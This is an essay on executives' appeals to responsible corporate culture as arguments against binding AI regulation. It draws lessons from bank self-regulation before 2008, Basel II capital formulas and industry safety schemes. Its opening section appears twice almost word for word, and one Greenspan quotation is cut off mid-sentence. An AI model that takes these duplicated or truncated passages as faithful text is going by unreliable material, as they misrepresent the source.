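# Appeals to responsible corporate culture as an industry argument against binding AI regulation

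## What the argument claims and how to recognise it

An appeal to responsible culture is the argument that a company's own values, practices or pledges make a binding rule unnecessary or harmful. A binding rule is a legal duty that an outside body can enforce with a penalty or an order. OpenAI (2024) made a small part of this argument in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal commitments on AI had "reinforced our existing practices".

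Taken alone, nothing. It is a report about OpenAI, and a state senator could accept every word of it and still vote for the bill. To turn it into an objection, the reader has to supply the rest:

1. The company follows good safety practice now.
2. It will go on doing so, out of values, self-interest or concern for its reputation.
3. A binding rule would therefore add little.
4. A binding rule would also do harm, because it is rigid or soon goes out of date.

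So legislators should pass no rule, or none yet.

Kwon did not state all of this, and the letter as a whole asks for federal regulation. Executives rarely state the whole argument. They usually state premise 1, "we already do this", and leave listeners to infer that a law would add little, which is the redundancy claim. Premise 4 often appears as the lag claim, that fixed rules go out of date faster than legislators can amend them. Premise 2 tends to go unstated, but I would be surprised if any version of the argument could do without it, because a law governs what a company does next year, perhaps under a new chief executive or with a rival about to release a better product.

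## What the argument claims and how to recognise it

An appeal to responsible culture is the argument that a company's own values, practices or pledges make a binding rule unnecessary or harmful. A binding rule is a legal duty that an outside body can enforce with a penalty or an order. OpenAI (2024) made a small part of this argument in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal commitments on AI had "reinforced our existing practices".

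Taken alone, nothing. It is a report about OpenAI, and a state senator could accept every word of it and still vote for the bill. To turn it into an objection, the reader has to supply the rest:

1. The company follows good safety practice now.
2. It will go on doing so, out of values, self-interest or concern for its reputation.
3. A binding rule would therefore add little.
4. A binding rule would also do harm, because it is rigid or soon goes out of date.

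So legislators should pass no rule, or none yet.

Kwon did not write all of this down and, in the letter as a whole, asked for federal regulation. Executives rarely state the full argument. They usually state premise 1, "we already do this", and leave listeners to infer that a law would add little, which is the redundancy claim. Premise 4 often appears as the lag claim, that fixed rules go out of date faster than legislators can amend them. Premise 2 is usually unstated, but the argument depends heavily on it because a law governs what a company does next year, perhaps under a new chief executive or with a rival about to release a better product.

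There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3. A law applies to every developer in its scope, so one company's good conduct shows at most that the law would add little for that company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted six companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety policy and had not done so. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the promise.

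Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If a rule only repeats what a company already does, complying with it should add little burden. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047, made roughly this point in reply to OpenAI, saying that the bill asked the labs to do what they had already committed to doing, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A company could answer that the rule might lock in today's method when a better one is on the way, or bring paperwork and lawsuits that the practice alone does not. Those are reasonable worries, but they concern the wording of a particular bill, and a company that raises them should be able to point to the clause. If the company objects because the rule requires more than it does now, premise 3 is false.

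### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and the range of rules

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies can spread quickly. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a first filter. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor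 revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. This filter is rough because, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*, computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework. A good framework commits the company to put safeguards of a stated strength in place if tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and to pause if it cannot. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that existed in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere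 lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. They call the benchmark aspirational, so the low marks are less damning than they look. A more informative figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision any of its peers had already adopted on each criterion. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, though California and the EU now attach legal duties to them.

Under self-regulation, firms set and police their own standards, alone or through an industry body. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of approaches from self-regulation to licensing. Governments can encourage voluntary standards and help outside bodies certify the firms that meet them. They can make the standards compulsory and let a supervisory authority name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. Or they can require a licence before a company widely deploys a model, and possibly before it trains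 one, as they do for new drugs and experimental aircraft. Licensing lets the authority stop a company before a breach instead of fining it afterwards.

Voluntary self-regulation gives an industry no power to compel compliance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use and judged that seven could serve as a main lever for a national regulator, but only one could for an industry regulating itself. These are largely one author's judgements, and they assume self-regulation without an independent certifier. Self-regulation rates lower because voluntary commitments mostly formalise what the signatories already do and do not bind anyone else.

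Compulsory rules also vary in how specific they are. A law can require frontier systems to be "safe and secure", or it can prescribe the test protocol. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules "can quickly become outdated", and they think developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They still recommend binding duties, starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding detail as regulators learn. Premise 4 is therefore weaker than it sounds, because someone can accept the lag claim and conclude that the law should be broad, not that there should be no law.

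### Never, or not yet

The strong version of the appeal rejects binding rules altogether. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to this position at a conference in September 2026. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Huang argued that companies can solve safety problems themselves and that new laws are unnecessary. He said a company that notices a product is unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

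The deferring version holds that a rule would come too early. The worry behind it is serious. Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature government action could risk "ossification", where the law becomes fixed around an immature understanding of the technology. Yet they also think self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, and they want governments to start on standards and reporting immediately. They consider licensing, the strictest tool, warranted where evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

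That kind of condition makes "not yet" a position one can argue with. Without it, an executive can repeat "not yet" every year, and the deferring version of the argument then has the same effect as the strong one.

### Culture, practice and pledge

Executives often speak as if a company's culture, practices and pledges were the same thing. Kwon, for example, wrote in his letter that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which he described as including voluntary commitments. OpenAI made its commitments to the White House in July 2023, three months before the order, which imposed reporting requirements. An earlier passage of the letter gets the sequence right. The slip is small, but it merges a promise with a legal instrument, and the sentence that follows it in the letter adds the company's practices as well.

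A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce as such. Its text proves only that the company made it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the labs design the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and then report on themselves. A company can therefore create "the illusion" of significant action while changing nothing, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns. A pledge is evidence for premise 1 only if the company has a record of keeping it that someone else can check.

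Practice is what the company does, such as the tests it runs and the releases it holds back. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed its AI agent Muse for several months over safety and security. A delay is better evidence than a promise, but outsiders can't see the reason for it. They would need test results and dated decisions to rule out an ordinary product delay. Companies also sometimes do less than they pledged. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues, who report the case, add that a company may also do more in private than it publishes. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its pledge or kept it without publishing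 the evidence.

Safety culture is even harder to show. The term means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk when no rule compels it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the term comes from the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture by visiting plants and reviewing documents and procedures. Managers cannot simply install it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the scholar Susan Silbey's warning against treating culture like an operating system, and describes it instead as what makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior operator overruling a senior one when safety demands it. So good evidence would be a case where a junior engineer stopped a launch and did not suffer for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that auditors look past written policies and ask whether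 a company actively searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident.

Hardly anyone collects this evidence. Audits of organisational safety are "not common" in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Eight of the twelve companies' own frameworks scored 10% or less for risk culture. xAI's was among the better ones, at 50%, but these scores measure what a company wrote down rather than its culture in practice.

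### Values and self-interest

Premise 2, that good practice will last, can rest on quite different grounds, and Zuckerberg used several in his post about Muse. He was arguing against a coordinated slowdown of AI development, not against a particular bill, but the reasoning is the same. He wrote that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so labs have a "strong natural incentive" to fix them. He also appealed to both values and self-interest when he called the Muse delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". And he said that companies already face "significant liability" for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

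If the argument rests on a company's values, the evidence has to come from occasions when the company gave something up for safety. A delay that also improved the product is weak evidence, because a purely commercial firm might have made the same choice. Values also belong to particular people, who can leave the company or lose an argument with investors.

Self-interest is sturdier than good culture in that it does not depend on anyone's character, but it mainly protects customers. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer will complain or leave. But someone who uses an agent to break into a hospital's network will be satisfied if it does what he asks, and the hospital is not a party to the sale. Economists call such harms to third parties negative externalities. Schuett and colleagues give them as a reason not to rely on self-regulation, and add that the damage could exceed what a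 developer could pay. They also expect market incentives to push developers towards spending too little on safety, especially if companies believe that the winner of a race takes everything.

Liability could close some of this gap, but it is a legal duty that courts enforce from outside the company. Zuckerberg's point about liability may therefore support the respectable position that existing law is enough, but it cannot show that companies would behave well without law. Reputation is a weak check for a different reason, because a company's reputation suffers only from conduct that outsiders find out about.

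### A test for spotting the argument

Companies object to safety laws for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with culture. An objection is an appeal to culture if it would no longer stand if the company had no safety programme.

Most of the arguments in Kwon's letter would be just as strong coming from a company with no safety staff. He argued that national security belongs with federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, that the United States has to keep its lead over China, and that engineers might leave California. The same is true of the objections from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's position. These objections may be right or wrong, but attacking a company's safety record does not answer them.

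Huang's claim that companies can solve safety problems themselves depends on what companies do, so it fails if they do no safety work. Zuckerberg's argument fails in that case too. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, but a lab with that incentive and no safety programme would be a counterexample to his theory that the incentive leads labs to act safely.

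The claim that rules lag behind technology holds however well or badly a company behaves, since a rule that names an obsolete test is out of date either way. The claim becomes part of the appeal to corporate culture when someone uses it to argue for having no rule and relies on the company's good conduct to cover the risk in the meantime.

None of this shows whether the speaker is sincere. Critics have long suspected that companies are not, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes up Ben Wagner's phrase "ethics washing" for talk of ethics that helps private companies avoid regulation. But an executive can be sincere and still wrong about what will happen next year or what a competitor will do, and even a cynical executive may be right that a clause is badly drafted. The test works best on single sentences, because most letters contain more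 than one kind of reason. If OpenAI had no safety programme in August 2024, Kwon would have had to delete his remark about existing practices, but he could have sent nearly all the rest of his letter unchanged.

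## Banks' own risk management before the 2008 crisis

Bankers made much the same argument long before AI companies did, and financial regulators largely accepted it. From the mid-1990s, American officials relied increasingly on large banks' internal controls to keep the financial system safe. They left some markets unregulated and wrote some rules that used banks' own estimates of their risks. In 2008, several of the firms with the most elaborate controls failed or needed rescue. Later inquiries recorded in unusual detail what those involved had said before the crisis.

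The bankers' version of the argument relied more on self-interest than on good character. Bankers argued that a bank that misjudges a risk loses its shareholders' money, and the firms that lend to it stand to lose too, so all of them have reason to be careful without a regulator telling them to. Bankers thus gave a reason why good practice would last, whereas AI executives tend to leave theirs unstated.

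### The dealers' framework and the defeat of Brooksley Born

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's ability to repay its debts. Dealers sold many derivatives "over the counter", meaning privately rather than on an exchange. Wall Street securities firms often sold them through affiliates that no securities regulator directly supervised. By early 1995 derivatives had been involved in several large losses, and some members of Congress wanted to control them.

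Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, CS First Boston, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers and Lehman Brothers responded that March with a voluntary framework, drawn up through an industry committee called the Derivatives Policy Group. The six firms agreed to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The Los Angeles Times (1995) put their share of the derivatives business at more than 90% and wrote that they were "clearly hoping to forestall action in Congress". The group's chairman, E. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, who had previously run the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that early-warning systems like the group's would have made the recent collapses of Barings bank and of Orange County's finances much less likely.

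Corrigan may well have been right about that, and regulators already held similar views. In a 1994 paper, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reasoned that market forces give firms "significant incentives" to build good controls, because a firm that doubts a trading partner's controls can stop dealing with it. The 1995 framework also gave the agencies information they had lacked, but no new power to act on it.

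Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, tried to reopen the question in 1998. On 7 May her agency issued a concept release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), which asked the public questions but did not yet propose a rule. The release presented the exercise as part of a wider effort to update the agency's oversight. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC responded the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. The dispute had begun before the release. POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, which draws on documents the government released years later, describes a pivotal meeting between the two sides in April.

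Part of the officials' case was legal and did not depend on how well banks behaved. American law could make a futures contract unenforceable if the parties had traded it off an exchange, so a regulator who suggested that private derivatives might be futures could cast doubt on existing contracts. But Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, also relied on the dealers' competence. He told senators in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony* that the parties to these contracts were mostly sophisticated institutions, well able to protect themselves against fraud and a partner's insolvency. This second argument holds only if the institutions could protect themselves as well as he believed.

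The Treasury proposed legislation to stop the CFTC from acting, and on 30 July Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, urged the Senate's agriculture committee to consider it very carefully. Less than two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, came close to collapse. The chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees then asked the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the main financial agencies, to study the market. In the record of a later U.S. Congress hearing, the Senate chairman attributes the request to the turmoil in the markets and the prospect that the CFTC might "unilaterally regulate" derivatives. Born had left office by the time the group reported. Its unanimous findings led to the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which put most over-the-counter derivatives between large institutions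 beyond the CFTC's reach. Congress passed it by a wide margin and President Clinton signed it.

Congress had written the exemption mainly with interest-rate and currency contracts in mind, and it became outdated as credit default swaps grew. A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt: the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. These swaps were a negligible part of the market in 2000, but by October 2008 they covered $58 trillion of debt on paper, and no agency regulated them. (The sum actually at risk was far smaller because many contracts offset one another.) Companies that oppose a rule often warn that it will soon be out of date, but the same can happen to an exemption.

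### Greenspan's case for private regulation

Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, gave the clearest official statement of the bankers' theory in a speech of 5 May 2005, *Risk Transfer and Financial Stability* (Greenspan, 2005). Critics worried that banks were passing credit risk to hedge funds and insurers that regulators watched less closely. Greenspan replied that lightly regulated firms usually face tougher discipline than banks, because their trading partners have money at stake and so check them. He added that government rules can even weaken that discipline if trading partners assume the state has done the checking. He concluded that private regulation "generally has proved far better at constraining excessive risk-taking than has ...".

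He attached a large exception to that sentence, saying that private regulation works less well where there is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. His example was federal guarantees of private debt. In the same speech he called for cuts to the "vast leveraged portfolios" of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies whose debt investors treated as nearly government debt. Other believers in what admirers called the Greenspan doctrine did not think markets infallible either. In another 2005 speech, in the collection of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the speaker defended the doctrine but conceded that private parties left entirely to themselves do not always protect financial stability.

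Greenspan's confidence in firms' risk controls was stronger than his evidence, much of which came from asking the firms themselves. Federal Reserve staff had interviewed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and about half a dozen dealers, and he reported that the dealers' controls appeared tight enough to make dangerous losses "quite unlikely". A study by an international group of regulators, also based on interviews, had found no "hidden concentrations" of credit risk outside the banks and judged that insurers and other risk-takers seemed largely aware of what they held. Greenspan did caution that some firms' stress tests missed important interactions, and he passed on a warning to investors not to rely solely on credit ratings. Three years later, the government had to rescue the insurer AIG. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported that AIG's senior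 managers had not known the terms and risks of its mortgage derivatives.

Greenspan also mentioned a counterexample. He said Long-Term Capital Management had grown so large and borrowed so much because its trading partners were "perhaps awed" by reputation. Those partners were sophisticated institutions with their own money at stake, but they had not done the checking his argument depended on.

### How a bank's own estimate set its capital

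Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and can absorb losses. If a bank makes $100 of loans with $4 of capital and $96 of borrowed money, it can lose up to $4 and still repay its lenders. Shareholders usually prefer a bank to hold little capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) states, "Banks have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold".

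The committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the major economies, had agreed a new set of capital standards in June 2004, known as Basel II. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank that meets certain conditions can use its own risk estimates to work out how much capital it needs. For a mortgage the calculation goes like this:

1. The bank groups similar loans and estimates the average share that will default within a year. This is the probability of default, PD. It also estimates the share of a loan that it would lose on a default during a downturn, after selling the house. This is the loss given default, LGD.
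2. A formula turns the average default rate into a much higher one for a terrible year. The supervisors set the severity, so that losses should exceed the result only once in a thousand years. They also fix the correlation, R, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. For mortgages R is 0.15.
3. The bank multiplies the terrible-year default rate by the LGD to get its loss in such a year.
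4. It subtracts the average loss, which it should be covering from income and provisions anyway. What remains is the capital requirement, K, as a share of the loan.

In symbols:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the average into a probability, and G is its inverse.

Suppose a bank expects 1% of its mortgages to default in an average year and to lose 20% of the loan on each default. G(0.01) is −2.326 and G(0.999) is 3.090. The expression inside N comes to −1.225, which corresponds to a default rate of 11.0% in the terrible year. Subtracting the average 1% leaves 10.0%, and 20% of that is 2.0% of the loan. Now suppose the bank revises its default estimate to 0.5% and changes nothing else.

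| Bank's default estimate | Default rate in the terrible year | Capital required | Capital on a $200,000 mortgage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11.0% | 2.01% | $4,010 |
| 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.25% | $2,490 |

Halving the estimated probability of default cuts the required capital by 38%. A bank with $1 billion of capital could hold about $50 billion of these mortgages on the higher estimate and about $80 billion on the lower one, even though the loans are the same. The estimated loss given default matters even more because required capital is proportional to it, so halving that estimate cuts the requirement by half.

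A supervisor had to approve each bank's use of the approach, and the Basel II text published by the BIS contains about thirty pages of minimum requirements on matters such as data, validation, audit and stress tests. The committee also chose its one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. Basel II was binding once a country adopted it, but the regulated banks supplied the most important inputs. Supervisors fixed the correlations for mortgages and other household lending, but the committee chose them partly by working backwards from large banks' own calculations of the capital they needed.

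A bank could underestimate both default rates and losses without cheating. When house prices have risen for years, a borrower in trouble can sell or refinance, so few loans default and the lender recovers most of the money on those that do. The committee told banks to report losses for downturn conditions, but that helps only if someone can predict what the downturn will look like. For a mortgage with a 3% default rate and a 45% loss on default, the figures in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprinted annex to the Basel II text, imply capital of about 9% of the loan, four and a half times the requirement in the first row above. Greenspan (2008), in *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*, later blamed this kind of error in the industry's risk models, whose data "generally covered only the past two decades, a period of euphoria".

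Greenspan was still calling Basel II "proposed" in May 2005, and American commercial banks had not switched to it when the crisis began in 2007, so it can't be blamed for the American mortgage boom. It matters here mainly because the SEC applied the Basel standards to a group of firms whose parent companies had no other supervisor.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

An investment bank such as Lehman Brothers consisted of a parent company and many subsidiaries. The SEC regulated the broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities for customers. No agency had legal authority over the parent, where much of the risk ended up. In 2004 the SEC offered the largest firms a deal, and five accepted: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. All but Bear Stearns had also been in the voluntary derivatives scheme of 1995.

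Under the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, a broker-dealer's parent company agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group and to report its capital using the Basel standards. In return, the broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to calculate deductions for risky holdings, instead of the SEC's fixed deductions, which had worked as a crude safety margin. The firms also had reason to join because the European Union was about to require foreign financial groups operating there to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the SEC could now serve as one. The commissioners approved the programme unanimously, but with misgivings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* takes the title of its section on the SEC from a remark made at the time, that if anything went wrong it was "going to be an awfully big mess".

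Any firm could leave at any time. A supervisor in that position can still ask a firm to hold more capital, but it has to consider whether the firm will leave instead, which would end the supervisor's view of the parent company.

Sources disagree about whether the 2004 change also let the firms borrow more. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) makes the common charge that the SEC weakened its capital rules to attract the firms, which let them take on more leverage (more assets for each dollar of capital). The models probably did reduce the capital the broker-dealers had to hold, since the firms would otherwise have had less reason to want them. But the ratios critics usually quote are for the parent companies, whose leverage the SEC had not limited before the change. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also noted that leverage at the five firms had been higher in the late 1990s, then fell,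 then rose again during the programme. The popular account that the SEC lifted a cap and leverage shot up is therefore probably wrong. A better-supported criticism is that the SEC could now see the whole group but did not stop the firms as their leverage rose.

### What happened to the five firms

All five big investment banks relied heavily on short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. In March 2008 its lenders pulled back, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. Days earlier Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks. According to stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, Lehman had $26 billion of capital behind $639 billion of assets when it filed for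 bankruptcy on 15 September, so a fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

Cox closed the programme on 26 September. By then it had no independent investment banks left to supervise, so closing it had little practical effect. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a critical audit that Congress had requested, is dated the day before. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He said that the firms' freedom to withdraw had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the programme and made it less effective.

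Cox had inherited the programme in 2005, so it suited him to blame its design more than his agency's use of it. The inquiry commission concluded that the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices, but did not. The two explanations are largely compatible, because officials who know that a firm can leave the programme always have a reason not to press it, even if no firm ever threatens to go.

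### What Greenspan took back

Greenspan changed his mind in stages. In a March 2008 article, reproduced in part in Naked Capitalism's *Greenspan Now Blames the Risk Models* (2008), he wrote that people who had trusted lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders must be in "shocked disbelief". But he still hoped self-regulation would remain the main safeguard of the global financial system, and he pointed out that the early trouble had been worst at banks "whose regulatory oversight has been elaborate for years".

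On 23 October he went further, telling a House committee that he had made "a mistake in presuming" that the self-interest of banks made them the best protectors of their own shareholders, according to the U.S. Congress transcript. He also said he had found "a flaw" in his model of how the world works. When the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether he had been wrong about regulation, he answered "Partially", though the exchange became famous as a recantation. He still thought that derivatives markets were working well, apart from credit default swaps, and that bank loan officers knew more about their borrowers than the best regulators at the Federal Reserve did. He warned that regulators who have to forecast which products will go bad will often be wrong, because nobody forecasts well.

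Greenspan attributed the failure to securitisation, in which mortgage lenders sold their loans to firms that packaged them into securities. Many lenders and packagers believed they could sell so quickly that their shareholders' capital was never at risk, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could pay. On his account, they were still self-interested but no longer benefited from being careful, which could have happened without any change in their character. Greenspan reluctantly proposed a binding rule that would require packagers to keep a meaningful share of the securities they issue.

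That explains the careless lending better than the failures at the top, because many large firms kept much of the risk. Lehman's property holdings were more than four times its capital at the end of 2007, and Merrill's top managers discovered late that the firm held tens of billions of dollars of supposedly safe mortgage securities. Citigroup's chief executive told the inquiry commission that holding $40 billion of mortgage debt with top ratings would "not in any way have excited my attention". These firms had strong financial reasons to look for the danger, and risk departments whose job it was, but they still missed it.

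The Federal Reserve also had the power to set prudent mortgage standards but did not use it. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, had raised predatory lending with Greenspan around 2000, and Greenspan doubted that a crackdown would succeed. Greenspan told the House committee that he had expected a board subcommittee to bring forward proposals if it thought them necessary, and none came. The inquiry commission called the Federal Reserve's failure to set these standards "pivotal" because no other body had the authority to do so.

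### The inquiry commission and its critics

Six of the commission's ten members endorsed its report in January 2011. They concluded that the crisis was avoidable and described a widespread view that "instincts for self-preservation" would keep major firms from taking fatal risks. The report adds that the firms had argued that a steady regulatory hand would stifle innovation. AI companies make a very similar argument today. The majority blamed more than thirty years of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation, "championed by" Greenspan among others. But they rejected the view that regulators had lacked power, saying that in many areas regulators had plenty and chose not to use it.

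Born was one of the ten commissioners. This deserves some weight in reading the report's finding on derivatives, because the finding vindicates a position she had argued for unsuccessfully in 1998. She later wrote of the "tragic results of thirty years of deregulatory pressures" (Born, 2013). Her involvement does not make the finding wrong, and Cox, a Republican appointee with no stake in the 1998 dispute, had told Congress in 2008 that it should close the gap the 2000 Act had left for credit default swaps.

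The other four members dissented in two documents listed with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions*. RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis* reported that Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas rejected "as too simplistic the hypothesis that too little regulation caused the crisis". They also thought it too simple to blame too much regulation. Their strongest evidence was that housing bubbles and bank failures also occurred in countries with quite different regulatory systems, which is hard to explain by American deregulation alone. Peter Wallison dissented separately, mainly blaming government housing policy, including the pressure on Fannie and Freddie to support risky loans. The majority disagreed, finding that the two companies had followed Wall Street into such loans rather than leading it.

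Fannie and Freddie had their own federal regulator, yet by the end of 2007 they owned or guaranteed $75 of loans for every dollar of capital. This makes it hard to treat the crisis as simple evidence that rules work and self-regulation does not. Several bank supervisors oversaw Citigroup, and Cox told Congress that the Basel standards, which the SEC had borrowed from commercial banking, "proved insufficient for commercial banks as well". However, John Snow, Treasury secretary from 2003 to 2006, testified that he had repeatedly asked Congress for a stronger regulator for Fannie and Freddie, with authority over their capital, and the commission found that regulators could have restrained Citigroup but did not. Still, some of the worst failures happened under detailed supervision, so having a law in place does not guarantee much.

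Greenspan's 2005 claim is hard to judge against the crisis because he made an exception for government guarantees. Investors assumed a guarantee for Fannie and Freddie, depositors at commercial banks had one, and after the rescue of Bear Stearns, other firms' lenders could hope for the same. A defender can therefore argue that purely private regulation was never fairly tested. But the claim is then of little practical help, because governments tend to rescue the institutions whose failure would do the most damage. Although the crisis gives no clean comparison between regulated and unregulated firms, it is good evidence against the narrower belief that large, sophisticated firms with their own money at stake will reliably spot a threat to their own survival.

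### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is between the Basel formula and an AI developer's safety framework, where the developer's own test results determine which safeguards it must apply. A developer that underestimates the danger faces a lighter requirement, just as the bank in the example did when it lowered its default estimate. The error can be honest in both cases. A test that fails to draw out what a model can do is something like a default estimate based on ten years of rising house prices. Voluntary commitments also share the weakness of the SEC programme, since a company can usually withdraw from or rewrite them just when keeping them becomes expensive.

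The comparison between banks and AI developers is limited because banks have far more data on losses. A bank with 100,000 mortgages and a default estimate of 1% should see about 1,000 defaults in an average year. If it sees 2,000, a supervisor has a reason to question the estimate. Nobody has comparable figures for how often AI models help someone build a biological weapon. A developer's estimate of that risk is therefore harder to check than a bank's, and banks' estimates went badly wrong despite decades of data. The lack of data weakens the case for trusting the developer, but it also means a regulator could not calibrate a precise formula.

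AI companies could fairly argue that private discipline might work better in AI than it did in banking. Insured depositors have no reason to monitor their bank, and other lenders become careless when they expect a rescue, whereas no government insures investors in an AI company against its failure. The five investment banks are a partial counterexample, because they did not depend mainly on insured deposits and their lenders still failed to restrain them until it was too late. Bank owners also take the first losses when the bank's loans go bad, while much of the harm from AI could fall on people with no stake in the company, which would give AI companies less self-interested reason for caution than Lehman had.

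Banks also had permanent supervisors, who could examine their books, refuse to approve their risk models, and demand more capital if they doubted the results. To the extent that Basel II made sense, it did so only because someone outside the bank could overrule its estimate. Comparable institutions for frontier AI are only starting to appear. A developer that asks a legislature to rely on its internal tests is asking for the trust that Basel II gave banks, but in most places no examiner can review those tests and reject them.

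## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The public tended to blame the whole chemical or nuclear industry for one company's accident, which gave companies in both industries a stronger reason for caution than banks had. The chemical industry, after a disaster in the 1980s, and the nuclear industry, after one in 1979, each set up a body to raise its members' standards. The two schemes are a good test of premise 2, that responsible practice lasts without outside sanction, because only the nuclear scheme had serious sanctions behind it.

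### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except near the plants.

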